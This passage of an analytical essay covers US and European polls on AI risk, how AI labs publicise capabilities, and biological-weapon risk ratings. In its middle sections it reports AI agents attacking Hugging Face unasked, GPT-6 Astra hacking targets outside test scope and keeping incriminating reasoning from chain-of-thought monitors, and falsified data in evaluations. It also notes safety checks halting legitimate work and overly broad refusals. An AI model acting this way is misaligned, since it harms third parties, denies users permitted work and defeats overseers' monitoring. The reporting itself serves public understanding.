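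Meanwhile, the panel as a whole became more negative. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 40% to 35%, while the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. The shift was smaller among people who had tried ChatGPT. So the apparent contradiction in the American surveys also appears when researchers follow the same people.

This is better evidence about causation than Gallup's comparison, because the researchers knew what people thought before they tried ChatGPT. But participants still chose whether to try it, and an enthusiastic grandchild, for example, could have persuaded someone both to use ChatGPT and to think better of AI. Most participants were also roughly in their sixties, about half had diabetes, and only 155 used ChatGPT often. Their opinions about AI in hospitals may also reveal little about their views on engineered viruses.

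The Swiss survey found lower acceptance of AI after ChatGPT's launch than before it, but it can't show why. Everyone in Switzerland lived through the launch and the news coverage that followed, so there was no unexposed group for comparison.

Researchers in the Netherlands tried to isolate the effect of news coverage on people's views of ChatGPT in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025). They combined 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 with a survey that questioned people several times. A program classified each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers estimated each person's exposure from the news they reported following. They found no clear sign of a growing panic in either the news or the public, and news exposure did not influence what people thought ChatGPT would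 do to society.

This makes it less likely that newspapers frightened people about chatbots in 2023, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the news in general. The method compares people who saw more of a certain kind of coverage with people who saw less, so it would miss the effect of a story that everyone heard and reacted to in much the same way. Coverage of ChatGPT in 2023 also differed greatly from the news of September 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies were warning about human extinction.

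### Good for me, bad for everyone

Many people who worry about AI are satisfied with their own chatbot. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since 49% of adults used chatbots, about six in ten users reported a benefit. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 50% of adults thought AI was good for them, but 42% thought it was good for society.

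These answers are consistent, because someone can save an hour a week with ChatGPT and still expect it to put their neighbour out of work. They also suggest that people don't simply generalise from their own use to AI as a whole.

Using chatbots can cause worry as well as relieve it. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of users felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. In an ABC News poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Chatbot users are in a reasonable position to judge this risk because some have direct evidence of it from their own use. However, they may be too hard on themselves, and people who have become dependent don't always notice.

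### What users know about chatbots

Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, found no sign that using chatbots teaches people that chatbots make things up. He reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, in which 49% of users and 52% of non-users knew this. The two groups were effectively equal, given the margin of error of 3.2 points for the whole sample.

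The question seems to have tested vocabulary as much as experience, because it asked about "hallucinations", the technical term for invented facts. Someone who had caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant could easily get it wrong if they didn't know the term. 21% of people wrongly thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI.

Many users also misunderstand where answers come from. Asked what a chatbot does when it replies, 44% of regular users said it looks up the exact answer in a database, and only 27% said it guesses which words should come next. This mistake matters because people have good reason to trust a database more than a guess. But many chatbots now search the web before answering, so the idea that they look things up is less wrong than it used to be.

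People do better when researchers describe a situation instead of using a technical term. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The scenarios covered 12 ways AI can fail, and 960 Americans each responded to one.

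Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that start earlier, such as a developer's improper collection of data. This would fit with people learning about AI mainly from its answers. The results also suggest that Mishra's figures understate how many people know that chatbots can be wrong. But the participants came from Prolific, a website for paid studies, so they may be more used to computers than the average person.

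People who know more about AI may be more concerned about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults that included a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among the top scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop "superhuman" AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the top scorers used AI about as much as everyone else, and frequent users were more open than others to letting technology companies decide how to develop it.

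The quiz makes the link between knowledge and worry look stronger than it is. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone inclined to believe alarming claims about AI would get both right without knowing much. Low scorers were also less impressed by AI's possible benefits. Only 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers, so some may have had weaker opinions about everything.

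### Three different 73 percents

By September 2026, news outlets had reported warnings from AI researchers and executives, as well as OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into another company's systems. Pollsters asked about the dangers in several ways. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) both covered a survey for Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covered one for Reuters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* covered one for the Associated Press. Quinnipiac University published its own results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

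| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | Whether they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most do, and even more worry about people misusing it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't |
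| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Whether they are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, October | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Quinnipiac's two levels of concern add up to 73%. In the Reuters poll, 73% worried about companies' precautions, and in the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. A headline such as "73% of Americans fear AI" could refer to any of these results.

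Someone could honestly agree with the question on human survival (73%) and not the one on extinction (33%). Quinnipiac asked about concern, and about something that future systems "could potentially" do. A person who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% could easily be somewhat concerned, because it would kill everyone, but would probably not call the risk high.

The shares giving stronger answers are much closer together. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned; in ABC's, 33% saw a high risk; and in Politico's, 37% called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk. So perhaps a third of American adults think AI could well end humanity, and about as many again are uneasy about the possibility. This is a rough reading, because "high risk" can describe a likely event or an unlikely but terrible one, and no respondent had to estimate a probability.

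The way a question is asked affects the answers, even within one survey. Vesti.bg's *Всеки трети българин ползва изкуствен интелект* (2026) describes face-to-face interviews with 1,002 Bulgarians in October. When asked for their biggest concerns about AI, 44% named job losses and 15% named the loss of human control over important decisions, but 75% said yes when asked directly whether AI threatened employment. A poll that asks Americans only about extinction will therefore find many more worried people than one that asks what worries them most.

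Quinnipiac University Poll and CBS News both found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, by 52% to 33% in Quinnipiac's results. In ABC's poll, hacking, job losses and economic inequality all worried more people than extinction did. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments gave the same order, even after reading about catastrophe.

Very few of the people who see a high risk of AI hacking can have watched an AI break into a computer, so they must have got the idea from the news, from people they know or from their general view of technology. Ordinary chatbots have not made most of the public complacent, at least about this danger.

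By December, attention had turned to misleading political content made with AI, which people can see on their own phones. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) covers a survey of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey after the midterm elections. More than seven in ten were concerned about such misleading content. More than half believed they had seen some AI-made or AI-altered political content during the campaign, rising to more than two-thirds among voters aged 18 to 34. These younger voters may see more of it, be better at spotting it or be more inclined to suspect it, but the survey doesn't show which.

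### Use, news, politics and trust

Two polls found little change in concern about AI despite the events of 2026, which should have had a large effect if news drives concern. In the Reuters poll, as reported by the Straits Times, 69% of people said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 39%, compared with 36% in August. If the two samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. The Quinnipiac University Poll found little change since March in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

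But both questions are about ordinary life. Someone could read about a cyberattack by AI agents, become much more worried about future systems, and still think that today's AI does no harm at home. To see how much the news affected opinion, pollsters would need to have asked the same questions about extinction or cyberattacks before and after the summer.

YouGov has asked about extinction over a longer period, and its results suggest that politics now plays a part in people's concern. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals and conservatives can use the same chatbots, so use alone seems unlikely to explain the 17-point gap.

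President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have reassured some of his supporters and worried some of his opponents. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. This gap doesn't appear on every question. The Blaze reported that the same share of left-leaning and right-leaning voters (17%) thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and WSHU reported that Republicans were slightly more concerned than Democrats about AI-made political content.

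People on both sides have little trust in those who make and regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% did not have much. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it, up from 62% in 2024. The higher distrust in September may mean that trust fell over the summer, or only that people trust executives less than companies.

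Distrust and worry are clearly correlated in the United States, as the trust view predicts, but we don't know which comes first. Someone may expect OpenAI's next model to be dangerous because they distrust the company, or may distrust the company for building a model they already think is dangerous.

Some of the most prominent warnings in September came from executives whom most people distrust, and the polls can't show whether people believed the warnings or were already worried. When Bryson Gillette asked people whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety, university researchers did well, and one in five said they would trust nobody.

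To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and ask regularly about their chatbot use, news habits, trust and fears. If people's trust usually falls before their concern rises, whatever their chatbot use, that would support the trust view. It would be stronger evidence than any number of one-off polls, but weaker than an experiment.

### Are the experts a better guide?

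In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%. Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of people who are concerned about such a disaster, so the gap between the two figures doesn't mean the public is overreacting. A researcher who gave 5% could reasonably be "very concerned", and in Politico's poll might have chosen "moderate risk", as 26% of the public did.

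The researchers disagree most clearly with the 17% of Americans who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. At least half of the researchers put the chance of that outcome at 5% or less. Some researchers are much more worried. The Straits Times report quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

The researchers may still be wrong. They know far more than the public about how AI systems work, but extinction also depends on how governments, companies and criminals behave. Researchers are also self-selected, since people who are excited by AI are more likely to make a career of it, just as hopeful Danes were more likely to try ChatGPT. But some people join the field because AI frightens them.

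Working with AI may not even produce consistent opinions. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, but an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. They may have been agreeing with whatever the survey proposed, which would make the 52% a poor guide to what people in the industry want.

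Experts' answers are more useful where someone can check them, such as on what a particular system can do, but even there the answer key needs some care. Li and colleagues changed the type of failure assigned to two of their 24 chatbot scenarios based on the consensus of eight specialists in responsible AI. A member of the public could also lose points on Bryson Gillette's quiz without being wrong, because it marked people correct for saying that AI can't experience genuine emotions, which nobody knows how to test, and that it can't run a successful company, which may not stay true.

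## How AI labs describe the gap to the public

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, yet much of what outsiders know about the strongest models comes from those companies. A company may describe the capability gap to governments, customers and journalists over the course of a few months, and it usually wants something different from each.

### The gap as a warning and as a sales pitch

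In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, although some systems could already beat the smartest humans in very hard intellectual competitions. It admitted that these systems were "spikey", meaning uneven in ability, but thought they were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to being an AI researcher. OpenAI didn't give a scale for this estimate or explain where it came from.

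The post was mainly about policy. In it, OpenAI argued for light regulation and called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. Calling the gap "immense" supported that warning because it suggested that readers had underestimated how far AI had come.

OpenAI also expected daily life to "feel surprisingly constant" while AI improved quickly, because the way people live changes slowly. If so, an uneventful year is poor evidence that AI has stalled. The claim is also convenient for OpenAI, because nobody can refute it by pointing to such a year. The post's forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 is easier to check. That September, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* credited the new model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so by the company's own account the forecast was, if anything, too cautious.

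OpenAI's November post was about how people use AI, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* presented it as a remark about how dull readers' jobs are. The Decoder also reported growing concern about an investment bubble as companies borrowed heavily to build infrastructure, context that OpenAI had left out.

By January 2026, OpenAI was calling a similar gap the "capability overhang" and presenting it as a reason to use AI more. Its post that month recommended wider access to AI tools and computing power and didn't mention any danger from AI.

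OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a longer report for governments, quantified the gap. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, a "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, measured by the number of pieces of text the model produces while working out an answer. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical Plus subscriber.

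These figures compare users with each other, so they don't measure how far any user is from the limit of what AI can do. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the measure is an imperfect proxy for this reason. Power users used almost three times as much reasoning per message, so part of the sevenfold difference presumably came from sending more messages. Someone who only wants to convert a recipe from cups to grams also loses nothing by using less reasoning. The figures for business users are more persuasive because their employers had paid for the advanced features. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never tried data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

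The report then describes OpenAI for Countries, a programme of education, health and security projects that already had 11 national partners. A government that accepted OpenAI's account of the problem could therefore also get help with it from OpenAI.

### What each channel tells a non-expert

People who don't follow AI closely are unlikely to read either document. They are more likely to learn about a model from the product itself, or from a news story based on one of these sources:

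| Channel | What a non-expert gets from it | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | New features and the best test results | Tests on which a rival did better |
| Product | Answers, refusals and interruptions | Why the product refused, and what it could have done |
| Executive's essay or interview | An argument in plain language | Which claims rest on tests and which are worries |
| System card | Detailed results, often with their limits | The few results that matter most |
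| Safety policy | Danger levels and what the company promises at each | Whether a particular model has reached one |
| Incident report | What went wrong and what the company changed | Incidents that nobody noticed or published |

Labs explain the least in the product itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that new safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. Someone whose agent stops halfway through a spreadsheet can't tell whether the agent was about to do something dangerous or the check stopped it by mistake.

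System cards explain far more, but they are hard to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has at least 33 figures and uses measures such as "g-mean²". OpenAI published the card's seven-point introduction separately as *Safety overview* (2026), but even that uses the phrase "steganographic CoT reasoning". There appears to be no published research on how well ordinary readers understand these documents.

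### GPT-6 Astra, from system card to headline

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its most prominent safety finding was about hacking. According to the card, if Astra has "the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws and work out how to use them against many well-protected systems, with little human direction. The overview and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) both include this condition. The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi left out the condition and described OpenAI's capability level as a "risk threshold", while Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* called the level a "threat level".

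Capability is what Astra could do if nothing stopped it, while risk also depends on who can use it and what safeguards they face. OpenAI claimed that Astra's capability was Critical, its highest level, but that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Android Central's headline presents the second claim as fact, but it was the judgement of the company selling the model.

The launch post, Android Central and Mathrubhumi all reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had said that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra also did well on this test, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. The 100% score was therefore not badly misleading, but the newer test was better evidence.

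OpenAI's boldest launch claim was about alignment, which is how reliably a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* called Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", but the alignment tests in the card compare it only with OpenAI's earlier models. Those tests can support the post's more modest claim that Astra is "our most aligned model". They can't show that it is better aligned than Claude or Gemini.

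There was also evidence against "most intelligent". Willison (2026) noted on launch day that Astra tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. One index isn't enough to determine which model is the most intelligent, and Astra led on several other tests. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* and 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, ‘the world’s most intelligent and aligned model’* both put the claim in quotation marks, and 9to5Google's headline added that readers couldn't use the model yet.

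Astra improved greatly on OpenAI's own tests. In one, models attempted extremely hard hacking exercises while the surrounding system contained an easier target they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, attacked that target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. On 9 September, after six days of press coverage of the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to stress that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

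The card also includes a less favorable result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its researchers simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Its methods included using fake identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the situation might be a simulation, so the institute doesn't yet know whether the model would do the same in a real one.

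Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one test, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo warned that low rates like this were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It had only three days for testing, and at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in about half of the samples.

The seven-point overview includes none of this. Its version of the point about alignment leaves out the card's closing mention of the limits of tests that a model can recognise.

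The overview does disclose the worrying result that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and Astra is better at keeping incriminating information out of it. Android Central summarised this as Astra being "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors", omitting OpenAI's caveat that it mostly saw such behaviour when it told the model to evade monitoring. But deep in the card, OpenAI also reports some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring just because it knew about the monitor. Android Central's summary was therefore closer to the full findings than someone who read only the overview might think.

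Many stories led with a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that he personally thought Astra had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. NDTV and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) both pointed out that OpenAI's official documents didn't claim this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) put Brockman's remark in the headline and the problem with monitoring in the opening sentence.

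A week later, OpenAI promised "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in a post for business customers, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. A manager who read only that post would have formed a very different impression of the model from a security researcher who read only the card.

### What "Critical" and "cannot rule out" mean

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's capability thresholds. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. High, the level below, covers abilities that could make existing routes to severe harm easier.

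These terms describe a model before its developer adds safeguards, but they are easy to misread in either direction:

| Term | What the lab means | A reader may hear something stronger | Or something weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The model has a dangerous ability and needs safeguards | "This app is highly dangerous to me" | "It can't matter much if free ChatGPT is rated High" |
| Critical | The ability has reached the top level | "There is an emergency" | "It's like a critical update on my phone" |
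| Cannot rule out | Tests didn't show that the ability is absent | "They found it and won't admit it" | "They found nothing" |
| Precautionary | The lab added safeguards without proof that the model needs them | "They know more than they're saying" | "It's a formality" |

OpenAI's phrase "the right tools and access" is also unclear. It could refer to ordinary hacking software, a connection to the target or a version of Astra with fewer restrictions. The ExploitBench results came from the version that OpenAI gives to approved defenders but not to ordinary subscribers.

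When a company calls its safeguards "precautionary," the public learns very little about how likely the danger is. Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a $20 billion loss if the model turned out to have a dangerous ability. Adding them makes financial sense whenever the chance that the model has that ability is above 0.1%, because 0.1% of $20 billion is $20 million. A company that adds them as a precaution could believe the chance is 0.2% or 60%.

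"Cannot rule out" is also hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how good the tests are. A lab that tests a model for an afternoon can rule out almost nothing. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach Critical, then ran more evaluations and concluded on 1 September that it had. Anyone who had taken the first statement to mean "they found nothing" would have been wrong within weeks. This one case doesn't show how often such suspicions turn out to be right. Readers would learn more if labs also gave a rough probability.

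Companies use these words differently, so a model that one company calls "critical" isn't necessarily more dangerous than a model that another company doesn't call critical. Google DeepMind calls all the thresholds in its safety framework "critical capability levels", while OpenAI reserves "Critical" for its highest threshold. In Meta's 2025 safety framework, "critical" described a level of risk at which the company would stop development.

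### Anthropic's alarm and Meta's optimism

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written some of the most alarming documents to come from any lab, but he hedges them carefully. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose writers had received the essay in advance, called it a "warning to the world" and told readers about imminent danger. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Few people will read the full essay to check these accounts.

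In a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei argues that AI's abilities have improved smoothly, while public opinion swings every few months between thinking that AI has hit a wall and thinking that a breakthrough will change everything. His claim is about the trend, whereas OpenAI's November post was about how much AI can do now, so people could be wrong about one and right about the other.

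In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for companies to improve AI more slowly. Amodei argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He acknowledged that the attack hurt nobody and did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

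His forecast depends on AI becoming much more capable without becoming much better behaved. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, which would make the forecast less likely, but Apollo's warning and the UK institute's results are good reasons not to take those tests at face value.

News reports kept different parts of Amodei's argument. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* quoted his fear of an internet takeover but not his explanation that this meant a botnet. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* mentioned botnets and explained that he wasn't asking companies to stop training models, but it called the attack on Hugging Face an "experiment", which makes it sound intentional.

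Amodei combines alarm with reassurance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, and that pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable. OpenAI also combines the two. It delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its protections, then advertised the model's judgement. The two companies' public positions are closer than their tone suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

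Google DeepMind mostly explains the risks of particular models in technical reports and model cards, which get less attention than an essay by a chief executive. Meta has been more reassuring in public. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg mostly described how AI would help people pursue their own goals, and mentioned safety only briefly. This emphasis isn't evidence that Meta's models are safer, and the company's technical documents may give a different picture.

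Slowing public releases could also make the gap harder for the public to see. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Consumer chatbots would then improve more slowly while the labs' internal models kept advancing, and people would have even less reason to believe a warning.

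### Being open without helping attackers

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing passages of text, but released only a small version. It explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating, and outsiders couldn't check because they didn't have the full model. OpenAI released it that November, after publishing larger versions in stages and finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may still have been sensible given what OpenAI knew then. But GPT-2 looks weak today, so people who remember the episode may be more inclined to dismiss later warnings.

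*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the underlying problem the "transparency-security trade-off". Openness lets people hold a company to account, but it can also help people who want to do harm. If OpenAI published exactly how Astra broke into a well-protected browser, researchers could check the claim, but criminals could copy the attack. If it publishes only the conclusion, readers have to trust the company. The problem is worse in biology, where a software update can't fix a weakness.

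In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would report tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). This wording lets each company decide what to disclose, so it can leave out a result without breaking its promise. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether it did so for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

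Researchers have tried to define how much a company should reveal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. A report gets 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three frontier model reports from spring 2025 to find where small changes would make results easier to interpret. The checklist is meant for expert readers, and a report could score well while being unreadable to everyone else.

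Other reviews have found large gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, most probably for much less prominent models than ChatGPT's. More than 90% covered how the model was built and how developers measured its performance, but over 80% had nothing on interpretability, the study of why a model produces the answers it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker Nvidia only 10% for telling outsiders which main risks it manages. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) says few system cards are updated after release to record failures and fixes. OpenAI's card for Astra does better, with changes on three dates in its first month, but people who read it on launch day may never see them.

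Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is one way around the trade-off. Independent testers with the kind of access employees have could check whether a company follows its own safety practices, without publishing details that help attackers. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would adopt the idea. The public would still have to take safety claims on trust, but not from the company alone. The arrangement will be much less useful if evaluators get only three days with a model, as Apollo did, or can't publish findings the company dislikes.

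The law could also make companies more careful about what they claim. Commercial pressure doesn't reliably favour accuracy, because a lab can attract customers by sounding safe, or customers and investors by sounding alarmingly powerful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in risk reports filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Similar disclosure has worked in American mining, where injuries fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. But *Unmitigated?* (2026), which compares the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with those that experts consider most severe, concludes that current disclosure isn't good enough to earn the trust of the public or regulators.

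Anthropic and OpenAI both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, so this test may soon apply to their warnings and reassurances. But securities law mainly protects investors, so a company may write little in its filing about a danger that falls mostly on other people unless that danger could also cost the company money.

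## Biological weapons: what labs say and what trials have measured

Users can test OpenAI's claims about programming by giving ChatGPT some code to fix, but nobody can responsibly test its claims about biological weapons this way. ChatGPT would probably refuse to help make one, and a user who did get real help would have no safe way to find out whether it worked. The companies also cannot safely publish all their evidence.

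Asking a chatbot innocent biology questions reveals little about what it can do. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it trains its public models to answer questions about dual-use laboratory work in general terms, leaving out detail that a novice could misuse. A biology student who gets a vague answer may conclude that ChatGPT can't give a more detailed one. Claude Fable 5 passes such questions to an older model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions affected "sometimes comically" broad.

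### From "can't rule it out" to "can significantly uplift"

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of protections than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic acknowledged in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, chief scientist Jared Kaplan said that Anthropic wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it couldn't rule this out. He also said that someone could try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". Both statements can be true, but a reader who remembers only the second will be far more alarmed.

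OpenAI followed with a post in June, saying it expected upcoming models to reach "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices with some relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. The company told Axios that it needed "near perfection" in its safeguards (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

In July, OpenAI gave that rating for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it. That is sensible, because if each model is only slightly better than the last, no single release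 will stand out as the first dangerous one.

Press coverage didn't always distinguish between a precautionary rating and a test finding. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that testing had revealed the agent could help non-experts carry out harmful actions, which is more than OpenAI claimed to have found. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treated the rating as a precaution and praised OpenAI for it.

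OpenAI gave the same rating to the reasoning model in its *GPT-5 System Card*, and in August 2026 its *GPT-5.6 August update* extended the rating to the new default model for free users. So within 13 months, people could chat, without paying, with a model that OpenAI treats as possibly able to help a novice make a weapon.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In 2025, the companies had said only that they couldn't rule out the possibility that their models could help. Those earlier warnings were also mainly about beginners, while this one is about groups with money and trained scientists.

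### Known weapons, new weapons and a threshold that moved

Anthropic sorts the danger into two levels, CB-1 and CB-2, where the letters stand for "chemical and biological":

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team |
| Kind of weapon | Already known | New |
| What the model must be able to do | Significantly help them make or obtain the weapon and use it | Stand in for one of a few world-leading specialists |
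| Anthropic's view of Mythos 5 | Treats it as having this ability, without full confidence | Not reached, but a much less clear judgement than for earlier models |

In July, Anthropic likewise treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. Judging that a model has these capabilities is a stronger claim than treating it as having them, but the new wording may just be a plainer summary of the same evidence. Anthropic described the help that the smaller Sonnet 5 could give would-be attackers as limited, again with some uncertainty.

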